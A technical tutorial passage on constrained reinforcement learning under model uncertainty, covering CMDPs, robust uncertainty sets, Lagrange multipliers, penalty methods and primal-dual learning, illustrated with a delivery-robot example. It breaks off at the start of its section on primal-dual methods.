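# Constrained reinforcement learning under model uncertainty: penalties, multipliers, and joint bounds on lost reward and constraint violation

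## Maximising reward under a safety constraint with an unknown model

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program takes actions, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to earn as much numerical reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds the requirement that a second quantity, usually a measure of safety, stay above a threshold. It suits tasks with two conflicting aims, such as a delivery robot that should finish many deliveries and rarely hit anything. A threshold is often easier to state and defend than a single score combining both aims, which would require designers to decide in advance how many deliveries one collision is worth.

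The problem is hard because the learner does not know exactly how its environment responds to its actions. It works from a model built from limited data or supplied by a simulator, but the safety constraint has to hold in the real environment.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers developed in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventories. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution p₀, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it assigns a probability to each action based on the whole history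 so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy chooses actions without randomness.

Each step yields a reward, and the aim is to maximise the total. Some authors add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Others let the process run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first total is at most H and the second is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. For most purposes, 1/(1−γ) can be treated as the horizon. As Grand-Clément notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), 1−γ can also be read as the chance that the process stops after any given step.

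A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, c, and a threshold, b. Write V_r(π) for the expected total reward under policy π, the reward value, and V_c(π) for the expected total of the safety signal, the safety value. The problem, in the form that Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give it, is then:

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≥ b.

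The simplest safety signal is 1 in a safe state and 0 anywhere else. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) uses this example. With this signal, V_c over a fixed horizon is the expected number of steps in safe states. Other papers require an expected cost to stay below a ceiling, which is the same constraint with c set to minus the cost and b to minus the ceiling.

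How much room the constraint leaves is a matter of some importance later. The Slater constant measures it:

ζ = max over π of V_c(π), minus b.

The quantity ζ is the largest achievable safety value minus the threshold. If ζ is negative, no policy meets the constraint. If ζ is zero, only the safest policies meet it, and any error in the model, however small, can make the problem look impossible.

### A one-step example

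Suppose the delivery robot makes a single trip and chooses whether to drive fast or slowly for the whole trip. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and driving slowly earns 0.4. The safety signal is 1 if the robot arrives without a collision and 0 otherwise, so the safety value of each action is its probability of a collision-free arrival. This is 0.5 for driving fast and 0.9 for driving slowly. The operator wants collision-free arrivals at least 80 per cent of the time, so b = 0.8.

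A policy here is one number, the probability q of driving fast. Its values are

V_r = 0.4 + 0.6q and V_c = 0.9 − 0.4q.

The constraint V_c ≥ 0.8 holds exactly when q ≤ 0.25. Reward rises with q, so the best choice is q = 0.25, with a reward value of 0.55 and a safety value of 0.8. Always driving slowly is the safest policy, with a safety value of 0.9, which gives ζ = 0.1.

Under this optimal policy, one trip in five still ends in a collision, which the constraint allows because it applies to the average over trips. Grand-Clément remarks that the discounted total is a random variable, and V_c is only its mean. Over a longer task, two policies with the same safety value could spread their bad outcomes very differently, one with a small loss in every run and the other with rare disasters, and the CMDP constraint would not distinguish between them. An operator who cares about the worst runs needs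 to constrain the bad tail of the distribution instead of the mean.

### Occupancy measures and the need to randomise

Both values in the example are straight lines in q because the policy makes only one decision. With more decisions, the chance of reaching a later state depends on what the policy does in earlier ones, so V_r contains products of the policy's probabilities at different states. V_r is therefore generally not concave in the policy, and ordinary convex optimisation does not apply to it directly.

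A change of variables repairs this. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected, discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

Some authors multiply the occupancy measure μ by 1−γ so that its entries sum to one. The reward value is the sum of μ(s, a)·r(s, a) over all pairs, and the safety value is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in μ, however many steps the task has.

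Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, since the visits have to be consistent with the dynamics. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ over (s, a) of P(s′ | s, a)·μ(s, a).

The left side is the discounted time spent in s′, and the right side is the flow into s′ from the start and from other states. These equations and μ ≥ 0 describe a polytope, a region with flat faces, and Grand-Clément shows that every policy, even a history-dependent one, corresponds to a point in it. Each point gives a stationary policy π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b), with any choice allowed in states the process never visits. Stationary policies are therefore enough. A CMDP with known transition probabilities becomes a linear program that standard software can solve, with one variable for each state-action pair and one extra inequality for the safety constraint.

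The same geometry shows why the best policy may have to randomise. The corners of the polytope correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has a maximum at some corner, so an ordinary MDP never requires randomisation. The safety constraint cuts the polytope with a plane, creating new corners partway along the old edges. Each new corner is a mixture of two deterministic policies. In the robot example, the uncut polytope is a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast". The constraint removes everything beyond q = 0.25, and the optimum is at that point. Without randomisation, the robot could only drive slowly, for a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.55.

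*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. So with a single safety constraint, a robot with thousands of states needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one of them.

Randomisation also breaks backward induction, the usual way of solving MDPs, which works from the last step to the first and picks the best action in each state separately. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the principle behind it may fail once there are constraints. Whether a risky action is acceptable in one state depends on how safe the policy is in other states, which a state-by-state calculation ignores. For the same reason, the best policy depends on where the process starts, whereas an unconstrained MDP always has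 a policy that is best from every starting state.

Grand-Clément observes that a randomised policy may also be difficult to explain in practice, for example in a medical setting, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. This concern applies to the robot example, where 25 of every hundred trips are fast and about 12 or 13 of those end in collisions, while the 75 slow trips produce 7 or 8 in total. The policy meets the threshold overall, but the customers whose trips are randomly chosen to be fast bear most of the risk.

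### Why lost reward and violation belong together

A learner with an imperfect model will rarely find the optimal policy π* exactly. Two numbers describe how far its policy π̂ falls short:

- the sub-optimality gap, V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂), where π* is the best policy among those that meet the constraint;
- the constraint violation, which is b − V_c(π̂) if that is positive and zero otherwise.

A bound on lost reward alone, or on constraint violation alone, is of little use. "Always fast" has a reward value of 1, so its gap is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45. It beats the optimal policy on reward because it is unsafe, with a violation of 0.3. Efroni and colleagues note that, in general, lost reward can be negative in a CMDP because the learner's policy may break the constraint. "Always slow" has zero violation but gives up 0.15 of reward, more than a quarter of the optimal policy's 0.55. Other safe policies can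 lose even more. A self-driving car that never leaves the garage satisfies every constraint about speed limits and collisions but completes no trips.

So the usual target is a joint one. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ that the user sets in advance, the learner should return a policy π̂ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε and V_c(π̂) ≥ b − ε.

Vaswani and colleagues call this relaxed feasibility, in contrast to strict feasibility, which allows no violation. The two tolerances can differ, though most papers set them equal. In the robot example with ε = 0.03, policies with 0.20 ≤ q ≤ 0.325 are acceptable. The reward condition sets the lower bound and the safety condition sets the upper bound.

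The failure probability δ is taken over the data from which the learner builds its policy, not over individual trips. With δ = 0.01, one training run in a hundred may produce a policy that misses the target, and nobody will necessarily know which run it was. In the other ninety-nine, the robot still has collisions, at roughly the rate the threshold permits. The tolerance ε should be chosen relative to the scale of the values. When γ = 0.99, values run up to 100, so a tolerance of 1 is one per cent of the maximum. In the robot example, a tolerance of 1 would admit every policy.

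### Sampling error and mismatch

The learner's model can be wrong in two quite different ways, and the guarantee above is much easier to get for one of them.

The first is sampling error. Theorists often study it with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner asks about. This removes the problem of exploration, since the learner can get data about states that would be difficult or dangerous to reach in practice. It draws N samples for each pair (s, a) and estimates each transition probability by a frequency:

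P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of samples that landed in s′) / N.

Suppose the robot's engineers do this with N = 100 for each speed. The standard error is 0.05 for the fast speed and 0.03 for the slow one. If both estimates are one standard error too high, at 0.55 and 0.93, the learner solves the constraint with these figures and gets q ≈ 0.34. The true safety value of that policy is about 0.763, a violation of 0.037, and its true reward value is about 0.605, which is higher than the constrained optimum. With N = 10,000, the standard errors are ten times smaller, and estimates that are again one standard error too high give q ≈ 0.26 and a violation of about 0.0035.

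Errors of this kind shrink towards zero at a predictable rate as data grows. For an unconstrained MDP with S states and A actions, Vaswani and colleagues cite a near-optimal total of SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples for error ε, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, and moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99, as a longer task may require, takes a thousand times as many.

The second kind of error is a lasting mismatch between the training model and reality. Suppose the simulator's floor has more grip than the warehouse floor, and the true chances of a clean arrival are 0.45 and 0.85. With a million samples, the engineers will learn the simulator's 0.5 and 0.9 to three decimal places, choose q = 0.25, and get a safety value of 0.75 in the warehouse. The violation of 0.05 does not shrink with N, because the samples come from the wrong distribution. Ganguly and Ghosh go beyond the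 ordinary CMDP because a policy that meets its constraint in simulation may break it on deployment.

### Uncertainty sets

The usual response to mismatch is to plan for a whole collection of models. At the centre is the nominal model P⁰, the one the simulator implements. Around it lies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition models that the designer considers possible. In a robust CMDP the learner judges reward and safety value each under its own worst model in the set:

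maximise min over P in 𝒫 of V_r(π; P), subject to min over P in 𝒫 of V_c(π; P) ≥ b.

The gap and the violation keep their definitions, with worst-case values in place of ordinary ones.

Most of the theory builds the set separately for each state and action. For every pair (s, a) it admits all next-state distributions P within a distance ρ, the radius, of the nominal distribution P⁰ for that pair. Three distances dominate:

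- total variation: ½ Σ |P(s′) − P⁰(s′)|;
- chi-squared: Σ (P(s′) − P⁰(s′))² / P⁰(s′);
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ P(s′) log(P(s′)/P⁰(s′)).

All three divergences have the form Σ P⁰(s′)·f(P(s′)/P⁰(s′)). *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) gives f(t) as |t−1|/2 for total variation, (t−1)² for chi-squared and t log t for KL.

The common form can mislead, because the same radius means something different for each distance. With ρ = 0.05 and the robot's nominal figures, the lowest possible chances of a clean arrival are these:

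| Distance | Slow (nominal 0.9) | Fast (nominal 0.5) | Safety value at q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| KL | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Under the KL set, even "always slow" misses the threshold of 0.8, so the robust problem has no solution at this radius. Under total variation, the worst case for the slow speed is 0.9 − ρ. The largest mismatch ρ for which the problem stays solvable is therefore 0.1, which equals the Slater constant ζ in this example.

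The distances also differ in whether they allow next states that the nominal model rules out, which matters for safety. Chi-squared and KL both divide by P⁰(s′), so a next state with nominal probability zero has probability zero under every model in the set. If collisions with pedestrians never occur in the simulator, they never occur in any model in a KL set, whatever the radius. A total variation set includes models that put up to ρ of probability on outcomes the simulator leaves out.

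An uncertainty set can also represent sampling error. Grand-Clément describes sets of confidence intervals around P̂, whose radius depends on the number of observations of each transition. If such a set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, then a policy that meets the constraint under every model in the set meets it in reality with at least that probability. This radius is derived statistically and shrinks as data accumulates, but a radius for mismatch has to come from another source, such as trials in the real environment or an engineer's judgement. Ganguly and Ghosh, whose method estimates the nominal model from samples, assume that ρ is known. That assumption matters because the worst-case guarantee does not cover the real warehouse if it lies outside the set.

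Treating each state-action pair separately is called (s, a)-rectangularity, and the main reason for doing it is computational. With a rectangular set, one can find the worst next-state distribution for each pair independently. For general sets, Grand-Clément proves that even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case value falls below a given number can be NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large problems.

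A rectangular set may have to include models that are known to be impossible. Suppose the engineers know that the robot may have worn tyres, which lower the fast figure by 0.05, or a faulty low-speed sensor, which lowers the slow figure by 0.05, but never both. The worst case at q = 0.25 is then the faulty sensor, and the safety value is 0.7625. An (s, a)-rectangular set that covers both faults must also contain the model in which they occur together, which lowers the worst-case safety value to 0.75. Under a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, the set can link the actions within one state, so it can exclude that model. It cannot link different states, as would be needed to represent a single wet floor that makes every corridor in the warehouse slippery at once.

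## How large a penalty must be and what it guarantees

The linear program over occupancy measures is too large to solve for a robot that steers by camera, and most learning algorithms accept only one reward to maximise. The usual solution to both problems is to move the constraint into the objective as a penalty for unsafe behaviour. A penalty that is too small leaves the policy unsafe, and some kinds of penalty also do harm when they are too large. The right size depends on how much reward the policy gives up for the last unit of safety. This holds for a single transition model, whether true or estimated, but the central step of the argument can fail when there is a set of possible models.

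### The Lagrangian and strong duality

The Lagrangian of a CMDP is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(V_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the weight on the safety value. For a fixed λ, L is the value of an ordinary MDP with reward r + λc at each step, minus the constant λb, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

To see how L encodes the constraint, hold the policy fixed and choose λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy meets the constraint, the smallest value is V_r(π), at λ = 0. If the policy breaks the constraint, L falls without limit as λ grows. Maximising this worst case over policies is therefore the original problem. Strong duality is the property that the order of the two choices does not matter:

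max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ) = min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ).

The right-hand side is more useful because its inner problem is an ordinary MDP. Problems that are not concave in the policy often have a gap between the two sides, but occupancy measures again let us avoid this gap.

Let v(x) be the highest reward value among policies whose safety value is at least x, so that v(b) = V_r(π*). *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) proves that v never rises as x rises and that it is concave. It never rises because fewer policies qualify at a larger x. It is concave because policies can be averaged. If one policy achieves v(x₁) and another achieves v(x₂), the average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, since the polytope is convex. Both values are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy has a safety value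 of at least (x₁ + x₂)/2 and a reward value of (v(x₁) + v(x₂))/2. Therefore v((x₁ + x₂)/2) is at least (v(x₁) + v(x₂))/2.

A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at b and lies on or above it everywhere else. Write the slope of this line as −λ*, where λ* ≥ 0 because the curve never rises. Any policy π has a reward value of at most v(V_c(π)), and the line lies above that, so V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π*) − λ*(V_c(π) − b). Rearranged, this is

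V_r(π) + λ*(V_c(π) − b) ≤ V_r(π*) for every policy π.

I will call this the price inequality.

Its left-hand side is L(π, λ*), so L(π, λ*) is at most V_r(π*) for every policy π. For every λ ≥ 0, the optimal policy π* gives L(π*, λ) ≥ V_r(π*), so the maximum of L(π, λ) over π is at least V_r(π*). The minimum over λ ≥ 0 of max_π L(π, λ) is therefore V_r(π*), which is strong duality.

Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, reach the same result with a shorter argument. They use duality for the linear program and extend it from occupancy measures to policies, a step they credit to a 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues. They trace the Lagrangian approach to Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs.

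In the robot example the Lagrangian is

L = 0.4 + 0.1λ + (0.6 − 0.4λ)q.

For λ below 1.5 the coefficient of q is positive, so the maximum is at q = 1 and equals 1 − 0.3λ. For λ above 1.5 the maximum is at q = 0 and equals 0.4 + 0.1λ. The maximum is smallest at λ* = 1.5, where both formulas give 0.55, the reward of the constrained optimum.

### The multiplier as a price

λ* is the rate at which reward falls as the operator demands more safety, given by the slope of v at b. Moving one trip from fast to slow loses 0.6 of reward and gains 0.4 of a clean arrival, so λ* = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the best q from 0.25 to 0.225 and the reward value from 0.55 to 0.535, a loss of 1.5 × 0.01. If the threshold were 0.45, "always fast" would exceed it, so λ* would be zero.

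With only two speeds, the reward lost per unit of safety is the same at every threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the robot also has a medium speed, with a reward of 0.7 and a clean arrival 80 per cent of the time. Moving from fast to medium loses 0.3/0.3 = 1 unit of reward per unit of safety, and moving from medium to slow loses 0.3/0.1 = 3. Because the curve is concave, this rate never falls as the threshold rises. At b = 0.8 the curve has a corner, and every number from 1 to 3 is an optimal multiplier. Ding and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimal multipliers at a threshold are the sign-reversed slopes of all the lines that touch the curve there.

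A bound on the price follows from putting the safest policy into the price inequality. Its safety value exceeds b by ζ, so V_r(safest) + λ*ζ ≤ V_r(π*), and

λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(safest)) / ζ ≤ 1 / ((1−γ)ζ).

The last step uses only the fact that reward values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). For the two-speed robot, the middle expression is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which is exact. The looser bound on the right is 10, since the maximum reward for a single trip is 1.

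The crude bound is practical because one can compute it before solving the constrained problem. Jain and colleagues find ζ by maximising V_c alone, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning task with c as the reward, and then set the multiplier cap to U = 2/((1−γ)ζ). The factor of 2 keeps U well above λ*. For the robot, U = 20.

### Why a fixed weight on safety fails

Adding λ*c to the reward and running a standard algorithm need not solve the constrained problem, even though λ* makes the Lagrangian's maximum equal to the right reward value. In the robot example, the coefficient of q is 0.04 at λ = 1.4, so the learner always drives fast and violates the constraint by 0.3. At λ = 1.6 the coefficient is −0.04, so it always drives slowly and loses 0.15 of reward. At exactly λ* = 1.5, every value of q gives an objective of 0.55, so maximising it does not single out q = 0.25.

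Strong duality therefore gives the optimal value but not necessarily the optimal policy. Some deterministic policy always maximises the Lagrangian, but the constrained optimum is usually a mixture of two such policies. Because the Lagrangian is linear, the mixture can maximise it only if the two policies tie, and sampling error breaks the tie arbitrarily. With the estimates of 0.55 and 0.93 from 100 samples per speed, the weight of 1.5 gives a coefficient of 0.03, so the robot always drives fast. If both estimates are one standard error too low, at 0.45 and 0.87, the coefficient is −0.03 and the robot always drives slowly.

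Ding and colleagues report that this failure of single-reward training to meet the constraints is called the "scalarization fallacy". The failure does not always occur. With the medium speed available and b = 0.8, any weight strictly between 1 and 3 selects "always medium", which happens to be optimal. But if the operator raises the threshold to 0.81, a weight of 2 still selects "always medium", which now falls short by 0.01. A problem with many states has many deterministic policies, and the jumps between neighbouring ones may be small enough to tolerate, but the designer still has to find a weight that selects the right one.

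### Charging only for the shortfall

A different penalty charges for falling below the threshold and pays nothing for exceeding it:

maximise V_r(π) − U·max(0, b − V_c(π)).

For the robot the shortfall is max(0, 0.4q − 0.1). Below q = 0.25 there is no penalty, and the objective rises at 0.6 per unit of q. Above it, with U = 2, the objective changes at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 per unit, so the maximum is at q = 0.25 exactly. With U = 1 the slope above 0.25 is still positive, at 0.2, and the learner goes to q = 1. The two kinds of charge compare as follows:

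| Weight | Policy under a linear weight on safety | Policy under a shortfall penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | q = 1 | q = 1 |
| 1.4 | q = 1 | q = 1 |
| 1.5 | any q | any q from 0.25 to 1 |
| 1.6 | q = 0 | q = 0.25 |
| 2.0 | q = 0 | q = 0.25 |
| 20 | q = 0 | q = 0.25 |

The right-hand column follows from the fact that each unit of violation adds at most λ* to the reward. A policy with violation d > 0 therefore earns at most V_r(π*) + λ*d. Subtracting the penalty Ud leaves at most V_r(π*) − (U − λ*)d, which is less than V_r(π*) whenever U exceeds λ*. So for every such U, the best penalised policies are exactly the constrained optima. The designer needs only an upper bound on λ*, and the crude bound of 10 would be enough.

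No ordinary per-step reward can express this penalty. If some reward r′(s, a) did, the objective would be linear in the occupancy measure and some deterministic policy would maximise it. But with U = 2 the only maximiser is q = 0.25, which is a randomised policy. The maximum in the formula applies to V_c, which is an average over all the trips the policy might make and can't be determined from a single trip.

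Moving the maximum inside the average changes the objective. Suppose the designer penalizes each trip for its own shortfall from 0.8. A clean arrival scores 1 and incurs no penalty, while a collision scores 0 and incurs a penalty of 0.8U. The expected penalty is 0.8U(0.1 + 0.4q), which is again linear in q, and with U = 2 the robot always drives slowly.

This adds almost no computation in a small CMDP with a known model, because the linear program needs only one extra variable for the shortfall. In a large CMDP, the learner can no longer use dynamic programming, which requires the objective to be a sum of per-step rewards. It can still follow the gradient of the penalised objective, but it has to estimate V_c for its current policy to know whether the penalty applies. Near the threshold, a small error in that estimate can switch the penalty on or off. For the robot with U = 2, the slope jumps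 between 0.6 and −0.2, so gradient steps of a fixed size overshoot the threshold in both directions.

### Turning one bound into two

Proofs about learning algorithms often end with a bound on a single number, the sub-optimality gap plus U times the violation. Since the gap can be negative, the sum might be small even when the violation is large, because a large surplus of reward offsets it. Jain and colleagues prove a lemma that rules this out when U exceeds λ*.

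Suppose that a policy π̂ has violation d and satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) + U·d ≤ ε, with U > λ*.

Then d ≤ ε/(U − λ*), and the gap is at most ε.

The bound on the gap is immediate, since U·d is never negative. For the violation, if d = 0 there is nothing to prove. If d > 0, then V_c(π̂) − b = −d, and the price inequality gives V_r(π̂) − λ*d ≤ V_r(π*). The gap is therefore at least −λ*d. Put this lower bound into the assumption:

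−λ*d + U·d ≤ ε, so (U − λ*)d ≤ ε.

Dividing by U − λ* completes the proof. In words, an unsafe policy can gain at most λ* of reward per unit of violation, while the penalty subtracts U. Each unit of violation therefore causes a net loss of at least U − λ*, and the total loss is at most ε.

With U = 2 and ε = 0.05, the lemma bounds the robot's violation by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The policy q = 0.5 attains this bound, so no stronger general bound is possible. This policy's reward and safety values are both 0.7, so its gap is −0.15, its violation is 0.1, and the combined number is −0.15 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.05.

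The inequality must be strict. With U = 1.5, the combined number for "always fast" is −0.45 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0, so this policy would pass for any ε despite violating the constraint by 0.3. Choosing U = λ* + 1 brings both errors within ε. A larger U tightens the bound on the violation further, but only if the algorithm can still get the combined number down to ε, which becomes harder as U grows.

### When the margin is small or unknown

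Everything so far requires an upper bound on λ*, and the available bound has ζ in the denominator. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.89, ζ falls to 0.01 and the crude bound rises to 100, so Jain and colleagues' cap becomes 200. But λ* is still 1.5. The robot then uses a penalty over a hundred times larger than it needs, because the bound must hold even for the worst CMDP with that margin.

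The two-speed robot becomes such a CMDP if we add a crawling speed that earns nothing and arrives cleanly 90.5 per cent of the time, and set b = 0.902. The best policy crawls on 40 per cent of trips and drives slowly on the rest, for a reward value of 0.24. Each unit of safety now reduces reward by 0.4/0.005 = 80, because crawling gives up a slow trip's whole reward to raise the chance of a clean arrival by half a percentage point.

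An oversized cap amplifies the effect of errors in the estimated values. In the analysis by Jain and colleagues of algorithms that keep the multiplier between 0 and U, an error of ε̃ in these values adds ((1+U)/(1−γ) + U)·ε̃ to the bound on lost reward. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of ζ = 1, which is one per cent of the largest possible safety value, U is 200 and the factor is 20,300. With ζ = 0.1, the factor is about 202,000. The bound on violation divides this factor by U − λ*, so it hardly changes, and a small margin mainly weakens the guarantee on reward.

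If the engineers overestimate ζ, the cap U may be too low. Suppose they estimate the crawling speed's safety from a hundred trips and get 0.932, which is less than one standard error too high. They would put ζ at 0.03 instead of 0.003 and set U to about 67, below the true multiplier of 80, so the lemma would no longer apply. If they then train on accurate data with a shortfall penalty of 67, the robot never crawls and misses the threshold by 0.002.

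That is a mild failure, and there is a reason for it. Even without U > λ*, the extra reward that an unsafe policy can earn is at most 1/(1−γ), so a combined number of at most ε implies

d ≤ (ε + 1/(1−γ)) / U.

A designer who doesn't know the margin ζ can therefore set U = 1 + 1/((1−γ)ε) and keep the violation to at most ε, provided that some policy meets the constraint. For the robot with ε = 0.01, the penalty is 101. Not knowing the margin is a disadvantage here too, because the penalty grows as ε shrinks.

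If no policy meets the constraint, there is no λ*. With b = 0.95, for example, even "always slow" falls short by 0.05, and the maximum of the Lagrangian decreases without bound as λ grows. A shortfall penalty still has a well-defined best policy, which is a compromise between reward and violation.

### Squared penalties and constrained exploration

One way to remove the kink at the threshold is to square the shortfall:

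maximise V_r(π) − β·max(0, b − V_c(π))².

The smooth penalty is no longer exact. It is almost zero for a tiny shortfall, so the learner always accepts some shortfall if the constraint's multiplier is positive. At the robot's optimum, the marginal penalty, 2β times the shortfall, equals the multiplier of 1.5, so the shortfall is 0.75/β. With β = 10, the robot chooses q = 0.4375 and misses the threshold by 0.075. Reducing the violation to 0.01 requires β = 75. In general, β has to grow in proportion to 1/ε to keep the violation within ε.

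Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, apply this penalty to a problem without an external reward. The agent should visit as wide a range of states and actions as possible while satisfying a safety constraint, for example before it has been assigned a task. They measure coverage by the entropy of the normalised occupancy measure μ, −Σ μ(s, a) log μ(s, a). Entropy is not linear in μ, so even the unconstrained problem has no equivalent per-step reward. The squared penalty also rules out such a reward, so adding it to this problem creates little extra difficulty.

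Their method alternates between estimating the occupancy measure and improving the policy. At each iteration it runs the current policy for a batch of trajectories and counts discounted visits. It then differentiates the penalised objective at the estimated occupancy measure, which gives one number for each state-action pair, and uses these numbers as temporary rewards in an ordinary policy-gradient step. For a constraint V_c ≥ b, the penalty's contribution to the temporary reward is

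2β · max(0, b − V_c) · c(s, a).

The penalty acts as a linear weight on safety whose size depends on the current shortfall. In the robot example with β = 10, a shortfall of 0.075 gives a weight of 1.5, which is the optimal multiplier. The penalty replaces the separate updates that other methods apply to λ. The shortfall and the gradient come from the same batch, so their errors are correlated and the estimated gradient is biased. Wolf and colleagues devote much of their technical work to bounding that bias.

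The theorem covers finite MDPs and softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability. The scores must vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, and the objective and constraint must be smooth functions of the occupancy measure. Entropy is not smooth near zero, so the paper adds a small constant inside the logarithm. The most demanding assumption is that small changes in the occupancy measure correspond to small changes in the parameters, and that the learner can always move a little way towards the optimal occupancy measure. The paper verifies this assumption for a policy with separate parameters for each state-action pair, but not for neural networks.

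They also need strong duality to turn the penalised result into bounds on gap and violation. Strong duality is a weaker condition than ζ > 0, and for a linear constraint such as V_c ≥ b it holds if at least one policy satisfies the constraint. They still need to know the multiplier λ*, because their formula is β = (λ* + 1)(λ* + √(λ*² + 2))/ε, and without ζ there is no general bound on λ* to use in it. For the robot's λ* and ε = 0.01, β is about 890.

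Under these conditions, the expected gap and expected violation are both at most ε after about ε⁻² iterations, each with a batch of about ε⁻⁴ trajectories. The total is about ε⁻⁶ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε requires about 64 times as many trajectories. Wolf and colleagues regard the batch size as a limitation of their analysis and expect a better analysis to reduce it. The guarantee applies to the final policy, whereas an earlier policy-gradient method for the same problem, by Ying and colleagues, had guarantees only for averages over training. An average can look safe even when some of the individual policies are unsafe. For example, one "always fast" policy and three "always slow" policies have an average safety value of 0.8.

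Wolf and colleagues compared their method with a tuned version of the earlier one on a grid world with holes to avoid, using ten random seeds. During the last 1,000 rounds of training, 92 per cent of their policies exceeded the cost limit by no more than 0.01, against 51 per cent for the earlier method. On a continuous-state task, balancing a pole on a cart that must stay within set limits, the figures were 94 and 53 per cent. The theory does not cover this task.

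In the grid world, raising β from 0.005 to 100 increased the time to convergence from about 2,200 rounds to about 10,000, while the final entropy hardly changed once β was large enough for the policy to be safe. Overestimating the penalty therefore mostly slowed convergence in this experiment, and by far less than the worst-case theory suggests.

### Letting the price set the threshold

An operator may not know what threshold to ask for. The figure of 80 per cent might be a guess, and the operator might prefer 79 if the last percentage point turned out to cost half the deliveries. Ding and colleagues let the learner choose the threshold along with the policy. The operator supplies a convex function h(x), the cost of lowering the threshold by x, with h(0) = 0, and the learner solves

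maximise V_r(π) − h(x) over π and x, subject to V_c(π) ≥ b − x.

At the solution, called a resilient equilibrium, the marginal cost of relaxing the constraint equals the multiplier at the relaxed threshold. The learner keeps lowering the threshold as long as doing so gains more reward than it adds to the relaxation cost set by the operator. With several constraints, it lowers the threshold further for those that reduce reward more.

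If h(x) = αx², the best x for any policy is its shortfall, and the problem becomes the squared penalty with β = α. The robot with α = 10 again settles at q = 0.4375. For Wolf and colleagues, the violation of 0.075 is an error that a larger β should remove, while for Ding and colleagues, the operator has agreed to lower the threshold to 0.725 at a penalty given by h. Lowering the threshold is reasonable if the original was a guess, but much less so if it came from a regulator or from the strength of a bridge.

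The method also works when no policy can meet the threshold. With b = 0.95 and α = 10, it relaxes the threshold to 0.875, and the robot drives fast on about 6 per cent of trips. With α = 100, it relaxes the threshold only to 0.9, the highest level any policy can meet, and the robot always drives slowly.

Relaxation also restores the bound on the multiplier. Instead of ζ, Ding and colleagues use a policy and a relaxation that together leave a margin m > 0. The multiplier is then at most the difference in V_r − h between the optimum and that pair, divided by m. For the infeasible threshold of 0.95 with α = 10, "always slow" with a relaxation of 0.15 has a margin of 0.1, which gives a bound of about 2.1. The actual multiplier is 1.5.

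Ding and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that should spend as much time as possible in one area and at least a minimum time in each of two others. The robot could not meet these minimums. A method with fixed thresholds produced a policy that neglected the main area. With relaxation, the robot divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. Their two algorithms both also adjust a multiplier. For one, the average gap and average violation after T iterations shrink in proportion to 1/√T. For the other, the policy at a single late iteration is within order ε of optimal after about 1/ε² iterations, under stronger conditions that include a strongly convex h and a unique optimal pattern of state visits. Both results assume exact values for every policy, and they leave versions that learn from samples to future work.

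## Adjusting the multiplier during learning

Primal-dual methods avoid the drawbacks of fixed weights and shortfall penalties by adjusting the weight on safety, called the multiplier, during learning. In each round they solve an ordinary single-reward problem, check how safe the resulting policy (the "primal" variable) is, and raise or lower the multiplier (the "dual" variable). The policies' average approaches the constrained optimum, even though every individual policy may be wrong.

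### The primal-dual loop

The loop starts from λ₀ = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. find a policy πₜ that maximises V_r(π) + λₜV_c(π), by running any standard MDP algorithm on the reward r + λₜc;
2. compute its safety value V_c(πₜ);
3. set λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − η(V_c(πₜ) − b), and if the result lies outside [0, U], move it to the nearer end.

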